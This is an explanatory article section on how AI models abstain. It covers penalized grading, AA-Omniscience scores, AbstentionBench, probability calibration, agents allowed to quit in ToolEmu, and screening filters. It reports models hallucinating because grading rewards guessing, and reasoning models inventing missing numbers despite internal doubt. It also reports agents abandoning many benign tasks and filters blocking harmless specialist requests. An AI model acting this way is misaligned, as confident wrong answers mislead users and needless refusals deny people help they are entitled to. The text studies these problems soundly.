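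| Confidence target | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

This is Chow's rule applied to an exam. Kalai and colleagues add that the model should be told the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is hidden, the test arbitrarily favours whichever model happens to be about as cautious as the grader. If the question states it, a single model can guess when mistakes carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

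In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of their earlier work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions. They also tried a simple remedy in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the remedy reduced both errors and accuracy for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the models were told the penalty for a wrong answer, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, however, the model picked the better of its two answers, so that result doesn't show the effect of abstaining.

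All four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, each scored below zero without the remedy, so each would have scored higher by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means more than 10% of the answers a model gave were wrong, although its instructions were to answer only above 90% confidence.

The experiment shows that ordinary grading can make a useful remedy look bad. It doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from the tests, or how much less the models would guess if developers adopted new tests.

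### Scores for models released in 2026

AA-Omniscience, a prominent test from Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, already penalizes wrong answers. It gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, across 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score, which runs from −100 to 100, is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly.

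In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in the Artificial Analysis results, answering 57% of questions correctly. Its net score was only 20, which means it answered 37% wrongly and abstained on about 6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered fewer questions correctly but had the highest net score, 33. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* also reports that GPT-5.5 had more knowledge than its competitors but indicated less often that it did not have an answer.

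By the time Artificial Analysis had added GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the best scores were higher:

| Model and setting | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max effort) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | at most 65% | at most 21% | at least 14% | 44 |

The figures for Astra are limits calculated from its net score and its absence from the top three for accuracy. Astra answered fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1 but came first because it gave fewer wrong answers.

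Both newer models still answered many questions wrongly. Fable 5.1 answered about 67% of the questions correctly and 24% wrongly, and abstained on only about 9%. A penalty of 3 points per wrong answer would make its score 67 − 3 × 24 = −5, which is worse than abstaining on everything. That calculation is a little unfair, since the model might have abstained more if the question had stated the higher penalty.

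Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers, as opposed to abstentions, among the questions a model did not answer correctly. It is about 73% for Fable 5.1 on the figures above. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that abstained on everything would have a rate of zero, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy, just as a classifier's error rate does without its coverage.

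### Questions that have no answer

Some questions can't be answered however much a model has learned, because they leave out information that only the person asking can supply. For example, if someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kg but doesn't give the dog's weight, the model can't calculate the dose.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collected 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions, covering missing details, false premises, unknown answers, outdated information and matters of opinion. It tested 20 models and measured how often each abstained when it should have. Pointing out the missing detail counted as abstaining. A smaller language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

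Models abstained nearly perfectly on a set of well-known unsolved questions but almost never on a set of medical cases with details removed. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well on average, although larger models usually answer ordinary questions better.

Training models to reason made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from, so each pair differed mainly in the extra training. The reasoning models' abstention performance was 24% lower on average. It also fell on mathematics and science, the subjects this training targets. The researchers made some of these questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question, and the reasoning models often invented the missing numbers and used them to solve the problem.

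Letting one of the models reason for longer, from 512 up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), made it more accurate on answerable questions but no better at abstaining from unanswerable ones, and sometimes made it abstain less. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

The models' written reasoning often expressed doubt before they gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. If so, part of the difficulty is getting a model to abstain when it already represents the problem as unsolvable.

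The rewards used in training for reasoning may be the cause. This training typically uses problems with answers that a program can check, so it rewards definite answers, and abstaining is rarely right. Kirichenko and colleagues found some support for this in a series of models released after each stage of training. Abstention fell after the stage that used checkable rewards. A prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model without causing many unnecessary abstentions, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness.

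All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and only two pairs isolate the effect of reasoning. The newer models in the AA-Omniscience results also use extended reasoning and have much better net scores than GPT-5.5. But the questions in that test have answers, so the results can't show whether the newer models detect a missing weight.

### Whether output probabilities predict errors

A language model gives each possible next word a probability, so engineers can use the same confidence score for text as for image classifiers. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested how useful this score is with 14 models fine-tuned for chat. The models answered multiple-choice questions from five datasets by giving a letter, and the researchers recorded the probability of that letter.

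The models' probabilities were too high. For example, usually fewer than 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence were correct, and more accurate models were no better calibrated. But as with image classifiers, probabilities that are too high can still show which answers to doubt.

Plaut and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well models' probabilities separate correct answers from wrong ones. AUROC here is the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher probability than a random wrong one. It ranged from 52% for Falcon 7B, barely better than a coin flip, to 86% for GPT-4 Turbo, and it rose strongly with a model's accuracy. Plaut also writes in a research agenda that models without chat fine-tuning have well-calibrated probabilities. Fine-tuning therefore seems to distort the information about uncertainty without erasing it.

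The researchers turned the probabilities into a rule for abstaining by choosing a threshold for each model, which required only 20 questions with known answers. They gave 1 point for a correct answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, then scaled the average so that 100 was perfect. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 to 27.0 and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2. Some improvements were less impressive, such as Falcon 7B's rise from −112.9 to −2.7, because any model with a negative score can reach zero by abstaining every time.

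Multiple choice avoids a problem with ordinary text, where a model can word the same answer in many ways. If a model splits its probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", each wording gets a low probability even though the model has only one answer. The test also covers only a single reply, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps before an error becomes visible.

### Agents that may quit

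A language-model agent uses tools such as email, bank transfers and smart locks. Suppose someone asks it to give a delivery worker named Alice Smith access to a house, and the contact list contains more than one Alice Smith. If the agent picks one, it may unlock the door for a stranger.

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would avoid such errors if their instructions allowed them to quit. It used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools and steers events towards situations where a careless agent would do damage. Another model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

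Each of 12 models attempted the tasks with three prompts. The first didn't mention quitting, the second allowed it, and the third required the agent to quit whenever it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely. On average, the second prompt raised safety by 0.17 and the third raised it by 0.40. The table compares the first prompt with the third for some of the models.

| Model | Tasks it quit | Safety | Helpfulness |
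|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

Average helpfulness fell by only 0.03, with the six proprietary models losing about 0.10 and the six open ones gaining about 0.04. Most of the open models rarely quit, so their gain can't have come mainly from quitting. Bonagiri and colleagues think the average fell so little because the agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. The low starting scores fit this explanation, but they also mean that quitting might reduce helpfulness more on everyday tasks that an agent usually completes.

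Plaut, who worked on the study, notes that it doesn't separate the effect of quitting from the effect of a prompt that mentions safety. An agent given the third prompt may have acted more carefully on the tasks it finished. He plans to add a safety prompt that leaves out quitting, and says the result needs to be confirmed on other benchmarks.

### Screening requests

Developers also train models to refuse requests that could help someone cause harm, and may add a separate classifier that screens requests first. Refusing a harmful request differs from abstaining on an unanswerable question, because the model may be able to answer it. But the screening classifier also faces distribution shift when requests cover new subjects or use new styles. Plaut also counts deliberate attempts at misuse as distribution shift, since people who want a harmful answer have a reason to send requests unlike the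 training examples.

As with the classifier for poisons, drawing a tight boundary around known harmful requests lets new kinds of harmful requests through. Drawing it around known harmless requests instead blocks those new kinds, but also blocks unusual requests from people who mean no harm.

As with detectors for rare unfamiliar inputs, most of what a filter blocks may be harmless. Suppose 1,000 requests in a million are harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. It blocks 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones. Now suppose that 50,000 of the harmless requests come from specialists in a field the training data barely covered, such as a branch of toxicology, and that the filter blocks 10% of their requests. It then blocks 14,490 harmless requests. About a third of these come from the specialists, who send 5% of all requests.

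Bonagiri and colleagues' results give some idea of how much caution reduces agents' helpfulness. Every instruction in ToolEmu comes from a user with no harmful intent, yet the detailed prompt led Claude 4 Sonnet to abandon 104 of the 144 tasks and GPT-4o to abandon 83. Many of these decisions were probably right because the tasks contain hidden risks, so the figures aren't rates of wrongful refusal. GPT-4o's helpfulness nevertheless fell by 27%. A model that can carry out more of the tasks safely has less need to abandon them, and GPT-5 reached nearly the same safety score as Claude 4 Sonnet after abandoning only 17.
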